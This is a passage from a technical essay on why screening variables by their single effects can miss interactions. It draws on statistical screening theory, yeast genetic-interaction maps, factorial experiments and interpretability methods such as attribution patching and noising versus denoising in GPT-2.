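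Other conditions limit the correlations among the variables and specify the shape of their distribution. When all the conditions hold, the screen works even if the number of variables grows exponentially with a power of the number of observations. In one simulation with 20,000 variables and 800 observations, Fan and Lv judged it safe to keep about 500 variables. Fan and Song (2009), in *Sure independence screening in generalized linear models with NP-dimensionality*, extended the guarantee to a family of models that includes logistic regression.

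For on-off variables, the covariance between the first variable and the outcome is p₁(1 − p₁) times its single effect. In an XOR with both frequencies at one half, this is zero, so the condition fails no matter how large the study is. In an AND with fixed frequencies, it is positive, so a large enough study would satisfy the condition, but when both frequencies are 0.001 the covariance is only about one in a million. The linear model also has no product terms. Researchers could add every pairwise product as an extra variable, but with 500,000 variants they would be back to the 1.25 × 10¹¹ candidate pairs that the screen was meant to avoid.

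Fan and Lv state that their condition excludes variables that matter jointly but have no correlation with the outcome alone, and they constructed an example:

y = 5x₁ + 5x₂ + 5x₃ − 15√ρ·x₄ + noise

Here x₄ correlates at √ρ with every other variable, and the other variables correlate at ρ with one another. When ρ = 0.5, x₄ has the largest coefficient, but its covariance with y is 15√ρ − 15√ρ = 0. With 1,000 candidate variables, the screen never kept all four relevant ones in 200 simulated data sets, whether each had 20, 50 or 70 observations. With 100 candidates and 70 observations, it succeeded 74% of the time, but it kept about 70 of the 100 variables, so x₄ would often have survived by luck.

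This example has no interaction. The screen fails because x₄ tends to be high when x₁, x₂ and x₃ are high, and their influence on y masks that of x₄. An experimenter who could raise x₄ without changing the others would see y fall by 10.6 for each unit increase in x₄. Intervention does not solve the problem when the part itself causes the opposing influence, as part i did by activating part j.

Fan and Lv's remedy, screening again after accounting for the variables already found, recovered all four variables every time. However, *Regularization after retention in ultrahigh dimensional linear regression models* (2013) points out that nobody had yet proved a comparable guarantee for this remedy.

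### Yeast with two genes disabled

The closest biological counterpart to ablating pairs of parts is a map of double mutants in baker's yeast. In 2016, Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues reported on more than 23 million double mutants, covering about 90% of yeast's roughly 6,000 genes, in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*. They bred the mutants with automated equipment and estimated how well each grew from the size of its colonies. They deleted genes that yeast can live without. Deleting an essential gene would kill the cell, so they used mutations that only weakened those genes at the experiment's temperature.

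The supplement to *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function* defines the interaction ε by

fᵢⱼ = fᵢfⱼ + ε

where f is a mutant's growth relative to normal yeast. If two single mutants each grow at 0.8, the expected figure for the double mutant is 0.64, not the 0.6 that adding the losses would give. Rewriting the formula in terms of drops gives

I(i,j) = −ε − (1 − fᵢ)(1 − fⱼ)

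The last term is zero if either gene has no single effect, so the two definitions differ only in sign for the pairs a screen is most likely to miss.

Costanzo and colleagues found interactions in about 4% of the double mutants, with about 550,000 pairs growing worse than expected and 350,000 growing better. The size of the defect from mutating a gene alone was "highly correlated" with its number of interactions, and essential genes had about five times as many interactions as other genes. A screen based on single defects would therefore favour the genes with the most interactions.

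Screening by single effects would not necessarily keep the pairs with the strongest interactions. *The strength of genetic interactions scales weakly with mutational effects* (Velenich and Gore, 2013) analysed the growth of more than five million double mutants and found that the typical strength of an interaction increased surprisingly little with the effects of the two mutations. A large single defect is therefore a better sign that a gene has many interactions than that it has strong ones.

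Some of the strongest interactions are synthetic lethal, meaning the cell survives losing either gene but not both. The map contains about 10,000 such pairs among nonessential genes, on the order of one in a thousand of the pairs tested. *Conserved rules govern genetic interaction degree across species* describes synthetic lethality as a combination of changes that are harmless singly, but they are not always harmless, since a single mutant can survive and still grow slowly. A screen for single effects could detect that slow growth, so the count of 10,000 does not show how many of these pairs it would miss.

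*Broad metabolic sensitivity profiling of a prototrophic yeast deletion collection* gives the prevailing explanation for the link between single defects and interactions. A gene whose loss slows growth must be active under the experimental conditions, and other genes can't be fully compensating for it. By the same reasoning, a gene with a complete backup will show no single defect.

A gene with little or no single effect may also show few pairwise interactions. Costanzo and colleagues found relatively few pairwise interactions among a family of transporter genes that can substitute for one another. If any one of three genes is enough, removing two has no effect, and only removing all three shows what they do. Counting pairwise interactions therefore understates how many genes matter only in combination, and it makes single effects look like a better guide than they are.

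### Variation in yeast crosses and in people

Crosses between yeast strains allow a different test because offspring inherit each gene from either parent with about equal probability. Every gene variant therefore has a frequency close to one half, and at exactly one half an XOR leaves no single effect. Bloom, Kotenko and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic interactions contribute less than additive effects to quantitative trait variation*, measured 20 traits in a very large cross. On average, single effects accounted for 43% of the variation in a trait and pairwise interactions for 9%.

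Pairwise interactions thus made up about 17% of the two combined. The formula above would give 33% if the traits depended entirely on AND pairs and 100% if they depended entirely on XOR pairs. XOR-like rules therefore can't be the main source of variation in these traits, but AND-like rules could still be common, because a mixture in which half the variation came from AND pairs and half from genes acting separately would produce the observed 17%. The pairs that Bloom and colleagues could identify individually were mostly weak and together explained 40% of the interaction variance.

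*Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits* found that weak interactions were widespread in yeast descended from several parent strains. It ran 1,200 searches, looking for the strongest interaction between each pair of chromosomes under ten growth conditions. The strongest interaction was significant in 687 searches (57%), but the median one explained only 1.5% of the variation beyond single effects. The study could not detect interactions that explained much less than 1.4%, so there may be many more.

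Estimates for human traits are less precise. *Estimation of non-additive genetic variance in human complex traits from a large sample of unrelated individuals* (Hivert, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2021) analysed 70 traits in 254,679 people from the UK Biobank. Single effects of common variants explained 20.8% of the variation on average. The estimate for pairwise interactions was 5.5%, but its error was too large to distinguish it from zero. Like the yeast figures, this estimate measures how much interactions contribute at the frequencies found in one population. It provides little evidence about rules that require rare combinations, because almost nobody has those combinations.

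### How often interactions have active parents

Factorial experiments, in which engineers vary several factors of a product or process together, give more direct figures on heredity. *Regularities in Data from Factorial Experiments* (Li, Sudarsanam and Frey, 2006) reanalysed 113 sets of published results. It counted an effect as active if it stood out clearly from the noise, and 41% of single effects did. Interactions were active in 33% of pairs where both factors had active single effects, 4.5% where only one did, and 0.48% where neither did.

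These rates support heredity, since an interaction is about 70 times as likely between two active factors as between two inactive ones. But pairs without an active factor can be so numerous that they contain most of the interactions. The table applies the same three rates to a system in which 41% of the factors are active and to one in which 1% are, assuming that active factors pair up at random.

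| Factors with active single effects | Chance of an active interaction | Share of all active interactions, if 41% of factors are active | Share, if 1% of factors are active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 33% | 70% | 0.6% |
| One | 4.5% | 28% | 16% |
| Neither | 0.48% | 2% | 84% |

A screen that requires one active factor misses only 2% of the interactions in the first system but 84% in the second. In the second system, a screen that requires two active factors misses more than 99%. The second system is more like a list of a million features, of which only a few affect any given behaviour.

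The engineers' rates may not apply to such a system. Engineers choose factors that they expect to matter, whereas most pairs of features in a network may have nothing to do with the behaviour under study. We need experiments on trained networks to find out. The calculation does show that even if interactions are much more likely between active parts, most interactions may still involve an inactive part. A two-stage search needs most interactions to be between active parts.

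Ordinary prediction problems offer some indirect evidence. Krishnamoorthy built a classifier that looks for informative pairs of variables without first requiring each variable to be informative on its own, and tested it on 24 real data sets and 16 synthetic ones designed to contain interactions. It beat every competing method on data sets with strong pairwise interactions and weak single effects. But across all 40, an established method called the Explainable Boosting Machine was slightly more accurate, even though it tends to overlook such pairs. Interaction-only pairs were evidently too rare in this collection to decide the overall result, although the Explainable Boosting Machine also used much larger models.

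### The argument that synergy is everywhere

Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Dark Matter*, argue that large systems are usually full of synergy and that standard statistical tools miss much of it. By synergy they mean statistical structure that is present in a set of three or more variables but not in any smaller subset. They measure its balance against redundancy, which is information that several variables share, with a quantity called O-information:

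Ω = (n − 2)H(all) + Σⱼ [H(xⱼ) − H(all except xⱼ)]

Here n is the number of variables and H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. Synergy dominates when Ω is negative, and redundancy dominates when it is positive. Two fair coins and their XOR have a total entropy of 2 bits, so Ω = 2 + 3(1 − 2) = −1. Three copies of one coin have a total entropy of 1 bit, so Ω = 1 + 3(1 − 1) = 1.

Liardi and colleagues proved that, for systems drawn at random from broad families, the average Ω falls without limit as the number of variables grows. With eight normally distributed variables, they had to draw more than a thousand random systems to find one in which redundancy dominated.

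They also showed why an analyst might miss the synergy. Models in which each variable depends directly on at most one other can never have a negative Ω. Models that allow only pairwise interactions can, but they underestimated the synergy when the team fitted them to data with more complex structure. The fitted models still reproduced the data's means and covariances to within 1% on average.

Screening by single effects would be hard to defend if most real systems were like this, but synergy in this sense is not the same as interaction. When two fair coins are tossed and the heads are counted, each coin has a single effect of 1 on the count and the interaction is zero, so a screen would find both coins. The total entropy is 2 bits and the entropy of the count is 1.5 bits, which gives Ω = 2 − 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5. The negative value means that synergy dominates by this measure, even though the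 count is a simple sum. Liardi and colleagues prove that Ω is never positive when one variable is any function of independent others.

Random systems are also a poor model of systems that evolution has shaped. A rule might assign an outcome of 0 or 1 at random to each of the 1,024 settings of ten on-off variables. If all settings are equally common, the variation in the outcome is spread evenly, on average, over the 1,023 possible combinations of one or more variables. Ten of these are single variables and 45 are pairs, so single effects would account for about 1% of the variation and pairwise interactions for 4.4%. Testing every pair would be almost as unhelpful as testing single variables. In the yeast crosses, by contrast, single effects alone explained 43% of the variation in a typical trait.

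Liardi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether large real systems are as synergistic as random ones. They suggest evolution may favour redundancy because it protects organisms against internal errors and a changing environment. More redundancy would mean less synergy, but it would not make screening safer, because redundant parts hide each other's single effects.

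## How a trained network is screened

Interpretability researchers can measure a single effect directly by altering a part and running the network again. Doing this for every part usually takes too much compute, so most searches start from a quick estimate of each part's effect. A search can then miss a part because the estimate is wrong or because the part has no effect on its own.

### The usual procedure

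The details vary, but a typical search has five steps:

1. Choose pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, and a metric for the behaviour. For the sentence about Mary and John, the corrupted prompt might use different names, and the metric might be how strongly the model prefers the right name to the wrong one.
2. Estimate every part's single effect on each pair of prompts, and average the estimates.
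3. Rank the parts by the size of their scores and keep the top of the list.
4. Patch the remaining parts exactly, one at a time, and drop any whose effect turns out to be small.
5. Study the survivors together, for example by removing all of them at once.

Interactions aren't tested until step 5. The choice of prompts in step 1 already filters out any part whose activation is the same on both prompts, because patching can't detect it.

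In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) use this approach to find circuits, the sets of parts and connections that carry out a particular task. They score the connections between parts and keep the top *k*. They recommend running ACDC afterwards, an older and slower algorithm that prunes connections by exact patching. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the two methods together recovered a known circuit better than the quick estimate alone.

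Other searches rank parts by what they respond to. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes a search for the features GPT-2 uses to pick the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. The researchers ranked features by how selectively they responded to one name as the right answer, then ablated the top ten one at a time and up to 15 together. Ablating all 15 lowered the average preference for the right name only from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still chose correctly on 98.4% of prompts. The researchers concluded that the network has redundant pathways. The ranking may also have picked the wrong features, since a feature that responds to a name may not help produce the answer.

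### Estimating every single effect at once

Exact patching takes a separate run for each part. Attribution patching takes three passes through the network for each pair of prompts, however many parts there are. If M is the metric, and aᵢ and aᵢ′ are part i's activations on the clean and corrupted prompts, then

D(i) ≈ (aᵢ − aᵢ′) · ∂M/∂aᵢ

The last factor is the gradient, the rate at which M changes when the activation moves slightly from its clean value. A forward pass on each prompt gives the activations. One backward pass, the calculation used in training to find how each weight affects the error, gives the gradients for all parts together. On the Chinchilla prompt with 2.7 billion neurons-at-a-position, the method takes three passes in total instead of one for each neuron-at-a-position.

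The formula assumes that M changes linearly between the two activations. It also needs a metric whose gradient is not zero in the clean run. Syed and colleagues point out that this rules out KL divergence, a common measure of how far the altered model's predictions are from the original's. In the clean run, KL divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero and every part scores zero.

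### AtP* and its two repairs

Kramár and colleagues explicitly separated the two stages in 2024. They use attribution patching as a prefilter, then verify parts by patching them exactly, in descending order of estimated effect. Underestimating a part's effect is more serious than overestimating it, because an overestimated part takes only one extra run to discard, while they might have to verify most of the list to find an underestimated one. Their improved method, AtP*, addresses two causes of underestimates.

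Saturated attention is one cause of error in straight-line estimates. An attention head converts relevance scores into weights that add up to 1. When one token's score is far ahead of the others, small changes barely affect the weights, but a large change can move most of the weight to other tokens. If only one token's score varies, its weight is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s measures its lead over the other tokens. Suppose s is 6 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.878. The gradient at s = 6 is only 0.0025, so multiplying it by the change of 8 in s gives an estimated drop of 0.02, less than a fortieth of the true figure.

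AtP* recomputes the attention weights exactly, with the corrupted value in place, and uses gradients only for the rest of the network. Doing this for every head takes less compute than two extra forward passes. When Kramár and colleagues tested Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion weights, on naming the country a city is in, most of the improvement among attention parts came from this fix.

The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a part raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 11%, giving −0.999, the estimated total is 0.001, a hundredth of the true value.

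The repair, called GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates, with a small adjustment for the part's own layer. In a 36-layer model, blocking the later layer in the example would give an estimate of 1.00, and the average would be about 0.03, which is still too low but 30 times larger than the original estimate.

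Kramár and colleagues checked whether cancellation was the reason GradDrop helped most with three neurons in Pythia-12B. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as expected if cancellation were the reason. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect routes.

"AtP*: An efficient and scalable method for localizing LLM behaviour to components" compared methods by how many runs each needed to find the parts with the largest true effects, in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights. Plain attribution patching beat all the alternatives tested, and AtP* did better still. GradDrop helped less when results were averaged over many prompts, because cancellation depends heavily on the particular prompt, so the paper recommends it only for studies of a single pair of prompts. The paper also gives a statistical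 check on how large an effect the prefilter might have missed.

### How accurate the estimates are

Reports differ widely on how accurate the estimated effects are. Syed and colleagues found only a weak relationship between estimated and exact effects for connections in the Python documentation model, with an R² of 0.27 (a correlation of about 0.52). *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026), which compared attention heads with recordings of human brain activity, found much closer agreement. In Llama-3.1-70B, estimated and exact effects had a correlation of 0.983, and 19 heads were in the top 20 by both methods.

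The two studies examined different kinds of parts in very different models, so each figure could be typical of its setting. A few very large effects can also dominate a correlation. The Llama result is good evidence that the estimate finds the most important heads, but weaker evidence that it ranks the rest correctly. That ranking matters more when a screen keeps hundreds of parts for pair testing.

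Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to the altered part. Let δ be the change in the part's activation. Attribution patching uses only the gradient g, so its leading error comes from curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes:

change in M = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

H is the matrix of second derivatives. Zhang and Wang compute the middle term with a second backward pass and add it to the estimate. If the change is large, they can split it into several steps and correct each one. The table gives the average error on the five parts with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The "names" task uses sentences like the one about Mary and John, and in the "facts" task the network completes factual statements.

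| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works very well on names in GPT-2 and Llama but does little for facts in either Gemma model. In Pythia-410M, the activations moved so far that a single correction overshot and doubled the error.

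One head in layer 4 of GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th, so a screen that kept the top 20 heads would have discarded it. The correction moved it up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang also use the curvature term to flag unreliable estimates. They divide its size by the size of the original estimate and flag the estimate if the ratio is above a threshold. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all parts, and only 36% of the flags were correct.

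Attribution patching gets every part's gradient from one backward pass, but the correction's curvature term needs a separate calculation for each part. Zhang and Wang report that this takes two backward passes per head and prompt, or ten for the five-step version. An exact patch takes only one forward pass, so patching a head with a doubtful estimate would take less computation than correcting the estimate.

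In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) use exact patches to correct the estimates for other parts too. They noticed that many errors on a given prompt have the same sign, so they patch a small sample of parts exactly, take the median error, and add it to the estimate for every part they have not measured. They use the remaining computing time to verify the largest estimates. With 256 exact measurements per layer in Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they used the same computing time only for verification.

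Adding the same number to every unmeasured estimate makes the estimates more accurate, but it may hardly change which parts pass a screen. The estimates stay in the same order, except that some positive and negative ones may change order relative to each other when the screen ranks by absolute size. Both methods already found nearly all of the ten largest effects without this.

Zhang and colleagues also tried learning each part's typical error from earlier prompts. This cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual completion, but raised it by 52% on the names task in one of the two models they tested.

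### When better estimates cannot help

The layer 4 head had a real effect that the estimate missed. Better estimates would not help with the layer 10 head described earlier, whose true single effect is only 0.05 because other heads can perform the same function.

The curvature formula shows why even a perfect single-effect estimate can miss an interaction. When two parts change together, the second-order terms include one for each part alone, with curvatures Hᵢᵢ and Hⱼⱼ, and one for the pair. Subtracting the single effects leaves only the term for the pair:

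I(i,j) ≈ −δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ

Hᵢⱼ measures how much part i's gradient changes when part j's activation changes. Zhang and Wang note that their correction leaves this term out. For example, let M = 1 − xy, where x and y are 0 in the clean run and each becomes 1 when a researcher corrupts its part. This is the OR arrangement, in which M falls only if both parts are corrupted. In the clean run, both parts' gradients and own curvatures are zero, so every correction to the single effects is zero. But Hᵢⱼ is −1, so the interaction is +1.

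Verification can undo a correction made in the first stage. If a part's direct and indirect effects cancel exactly, GradDrop can still give the part a high score, because blocking the later layer reveals the direct effect. But exact patching measures the total effect, which is zero, so the part fails verification.

Screening can also drop a part that raises the output on half the prompts and lowers it equally on the rest. Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of their estimates across prompts, so the part passes the prefilter. But they define its true effect as the absolute value of its average effect, which is zero. A researcher who wants to keep such parts for pair testing has to look at their effects on each prompt separately or skip verification.

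### Testing pairs within a preselected pool

Some recent methods measure interactions directly, but only among parts that have passed an earlier selection. In *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) studied models that combine two kinds of input, for example to predict a film's genre from its poster and plot summary. They scored each image patch and each word using gradients and attention, then kept only the highest-scoring patches and words. They then estimated the interaction between each remaining patch-word pair across many random combinations of the other kept features.

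Hiding the highest-scoring pairs harmed the models' predictions more than hiding random pairs, so the pair scores are informative. The experiment doesn't show whether the discarded pairs included stronger interactions, because Kim and colleagues never scored them. Averaging over many backgrounds makes the pair test more reliable, but it can't recover a word or patch that the first stage removed.

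Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, tried to recover some parts that this kind of selection discards. They worked with features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder whose features can write to several later layers. Their method first ranks features by a gradient estimate. It then tests features near the cutoff in pairs with eight features safely above it, and moves a feature up the ranking if a pair restores more of the behaviour than its two features do separately.

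On the names task, with 50 features per prompt, the rescue step lowered the average divergence between the reduced model's predictions and the full model's from 1.33 to 1.22 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.91 to 0.82 in Gemma-2-2B. With 200 features, the divergence was the same to two decimal places with or without the rescue step. The gain may not be due to interactions, because a method that patched features directly, without a separate pair test, reached 0.81 in Gemma with the same 50 features.

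The rescue step also never tests a feature far below the cutoff, or two weak features with each other. It gives no credit to a feature that duplicates one already selected, because restoring both adds less than the sum of their separate contributions, and Chen and colleagues count only positive interactions.

Researchers can also choose a pool of features by activation. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, took the 16 most active features on each prompt and measured the output for 384 random combinations of them. A model with a constant, 16 single effects and 120 pairwise terms has 137 coefficients, few enough to fit to 256 of those measurements. Including the pairwise terms improved predictions for the remaining combinations in all 18 settings they tried. This method can include a strongly active feature that has no single effect,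 but it excludes weakly active features, however much their interactions matter.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, also selected features by activation, but for a statistical reason. Enkhbayar wanted to find features associated with positive or negative film reviews in a small language model while limiting false discoveries. The method needs an estimate of how all the candidate features vary together, and 4,096 sentences were too few for a stable estimate across 32,768 features, so Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation.

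Enkhbayar tested those features one at a time and selected 129, but acknowledges that the first step may have dropped rare, important ones. The third strongest feature was active on only 5.2% of the sentences and had a much lower average activation than most of the others in the top ten. Even rarer features could easily have fallen below the cutoff.

### Which reasons for screening carry over from genetics

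Like a geneticist, Enkhbayar works from observations and has more candidate variables than cases. Geneticists must work with the genomes people already have, so an association between a variant and a disease may be due to a neighbouring variant that people tend to inherit with it. A researcher with access to a network's activations, however, can alter one part and hold the rest of the input fixed.

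*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compares observation and intervention within the same models. It proves that, in general, the relationship between natural activations and outputs does not determine what an intervention will do. Two networks could behave identically on every activation that natural prompts produce and still respond differently when a researcher sets the activation to a value those prompts never produce. Gradients help because they describe how the particular network responds in directions in which natural activations don't vary.

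When ablating a single feature had some effect, gradient estimates predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91% to 97% of cases. A regression on natural activations did so in only 17% to 35%. The regression used only activations at the last token, so it predicted no change for a feature that is never active there, which may be one reason it did worse than a coin toss.

The network researcher can also choose the background, whereas geneticists get whatever mixture of backgrounds the population has. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads once by noising, with the rest of the network in its clean state, and once by denoising, with the rest in its corrupted state. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On the names task in GPT-2 medium, where the prompts differed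 more, the correlation was as low as 0.15. Which heads rank highest can therefore depend heavily on the background, and a researcher who doubts one ranking can compute the other.

Running the same network on the same prompt gives the same answer, apart from rounding error, but results vary from prompt to prompt. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) computed exact effects for connections in GPT-2 small and found that they varied widely among prompts of the same type. Resampling the prompts or changing the settings often produced a different circuit. General claims about a network's behaviour are therefore still subject to sampling error and multiple testing, even with perfect measurements.

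These problems are much easier to manage in a network, because researchers can usually write or generate more prompts. They can run the intact and altered networks on the same prompts, which keeps differences in prompt difficulty from affecting the comparison. They can also use new prompts for the pair tests, so they don't need the proofs of independence that let geneticists screen and test on the same people.

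The main reason to screen is to save computation. In a rough calculation, testing all 5 × 10¹¹ pairs of a million features with a Bonferroni correction requires an interaction to be about 7.4 standard errors from zero to count as significant. Testing only the 499,500 pairs among the top thousand features lowers this threshold to 5.3. The exhaustive search therefore needs about twice as many prompts per pair to detect an interaction of the same size, but it has a million times as many pairs to test, and each test requires new runs of the network.

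The main reason to screen a network is therefore to save computation. Even exact measurements of single effects can require so much computation that Méloux and colleagues restricted theirs to one task in GPT-2 small. Geneticists have a statistical reason to screen fairly strictly, because every extra variant they keep raises the strength of evidence required for all the pairs. For a network researcher, a looser screen mostly means more runs. Keeping 2,000 features instead of 1,000 raises the number of pairs from about half a million to two million, but raises the required strength of evidence only from 5.3 standard errors to 5.6.

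## What single interventions hide: alternatives, joint requirements and backups

A part's single effect, even when measured exactly, depends on the state of the other parts. Interpretability screens usually keep everything else working, so they miss parts that have a substitute. Genetic screens average over many genetic backgrounds and tend to miss other kinds of interaction.

### Two parts, four states

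The table shows three rules for two parts, A and B, each either on or off. The last column assumes B is on half the time.

| Rule | Both off | Only A on | Only B on | Both on | Removing A when both are on | Restoring A when both are off | Average effect of switching A on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | +0.5 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 | +0.5 |
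| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 0 |

Removing one part when both are on changes the output of an AND but not an OR, while restoring one part when both are off does the reverse. Both experiments change the output of an XOR, and the effect of one part cancels out only when a researcher averages its signed effects over both states of the other part. Removing both parts of an XOR at once also leaves the output unchanged, even though its interaction I is +2, the largest of the three.

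Removing and restoring correspond to noising and denoising. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that noising finds parts that are necessary to maintain a behaviour, while denoising finds parts that are sufficient to restore it. In its example, a made-up circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Noising finds both the head and the neuron, but denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean activation already reflects clean versions of everything before it. Restoring the head alone does nothing, since the neuron still receives a corrupted "Peace".

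In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this contrast to classify connections between parts of GPT-2 small. They searched for a circuit once by noising and once by denoising, keeping the same number of connections each time. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did, since parts that add their contributions show up either way. On the names task, AND connections mostly came from heads with different functions, while OR connections mostly came from heads with the same function. The ADDER connections contributed most to the output.

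The proportions of the three types depended on the search method. A search that prunes connections one at a time found about equal numbers of each, while a gradient-based search found far fewer ORs. The labels also depend on how many connections each search keeps, because an additive connection that narrowly misses one of the two lists gets the wrong label.

This scheme has no category for XOR and would label an XOR as an ADDER, because both searches would find it. Removing both sides of an XOR would restore the output, but removing two ADDER connections into the same part did much more damage than removing one. XORs therefore can't make up most of the ADDER group, although the group could contain a few.

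For a fixed pair of prompts, a noising screen mainly misses redundancy. In a GWAS, an OR usually has a clear single effect, and the difficult cases are XORs whose partner has a frequency near one half and ANDs whose partner is rare. A network researcher can reintroduce the XOR problem by averaging signed effects over varied prompts, and the AND problem by using prompts that rarely activate both parts.

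### Measuring the difference between noising and denoising

Vaidvanathan and colleagues showed that the difference between a part's noising effect and its denoising effect is itself an interaction. Computing it takes four runs of the network:

| Run | The part | The rest of the network | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | clean | clean | Y(clean) |
| Noising | corrupted | clean | Y(noised) |
| Denoising | clean | corrupted | Y(denoised) |
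| Corrupted | corrupted | corrupted | Y(corrupted) |

In the noising and denoising runs, later layers recompute their activations from this mixture. The three quantities are

NIE = Y(clean) − Y(noised)

PIE = Y(denoised) − Y(corrupted)

INT = Y(clean) − Y(noised) − Y(denoised) + Y(corrupted)

so that NIE = PIE + INT. Noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE), and denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE). The terms come from causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. INT is the interaction between the part and everything that bypasses it, including the other heads in its layer. It equals −I if the rest of the network counts as the second part, so a part whose work the rest of the network can do has a negative INT.

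Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derived an exact formula for INT and a limit on its size:

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (greatest curvature)

Here δ_M is the difference between the part's clean and corrupted outputs, and δ_B is the same difference for everything that bypasses it. H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the final output, averaged over the region between the four runs. NIE and PIE both measure the effect of changing the part's output by δ_M, but from starting points that are δ_B apart. If the later layers were linear, the starting point would make no difference. NIE and PIE can differ more as the later layers' response becomes more curved and as the clean and corrupted activations get further apart.

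In a test on six heads in GPT-2 small, INT grew roughly in proportion to how far the researchers moved each head's activation from its clean value toward its corrupted one. In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) derived a similar curvature formula for removing parts in two different layers by editing their weights. The experimental support for this formula is weaker, with a measurable interaction in only three of five examples of the names task in a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

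The formula explains why noising and denoising gave almost the same ranking when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. The table adds other tasks, all for attention heads in GPT-2 small. In the table's "years" task, the model has to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

| Task | Change to the prompt | Rank correlation of NIE and PIE |
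|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word switches between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Names | The two names swap places | 0.919 |
| Years | The first year's ending becomes 01 | 0.513 |
| Names | New names replace all the old ones, with none repeated | 0.509 |

The correlation was lower still in some larger models, falling to 0.10 on the years task in GPT-2 XL.

Nearly identical prompts make the two rankings agree, but they can also hide important parts. When the names only swap places, none of the circuit's four induction heads, which help detect the repeated name, ranks in the top 26 under noising. When new names replace the old ones, one of those heads ranks second. A screen can therefore miss relevant parts even when INT is small.

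Some benchmarks for circuit discovery also make interactions look rarer than they are. They use Tracr, a tool that compiles human-written programs into transformers, so the correct circuit is known in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that INT was practically zero in 99 of 129 such programs, for every part and input they tested. A search method could do very well on these programs and still miss backups in a trained network.

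### The circuit that picks the right name

The best-studied example is the names task in GPT-2 small, which researchers call indirect-object identification. The team that first mapped the circuit assigned 26 of the model's 144 attention heads to it. In the sentence about Mary and John, nine heads detect that John occurs twice. Four "S-inhibition" heads then steer three "name movers" away from John, and the name movers copy Mary to the output. Two negative name movers make the right answer less likely. The other eight heads are backup name movers, which the team found by removing the three name movers together.

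The table gives Vaidyanathan and colleagues' averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9. The ranks order all 144 heads from most helpful to most harmful.

| Head | Role | PIE (rank) | NIE (rank) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| L10H10 | Backup | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
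| L9H0 | Backup | 0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) | −0.100 |
| L5H5 | Detects repetition | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

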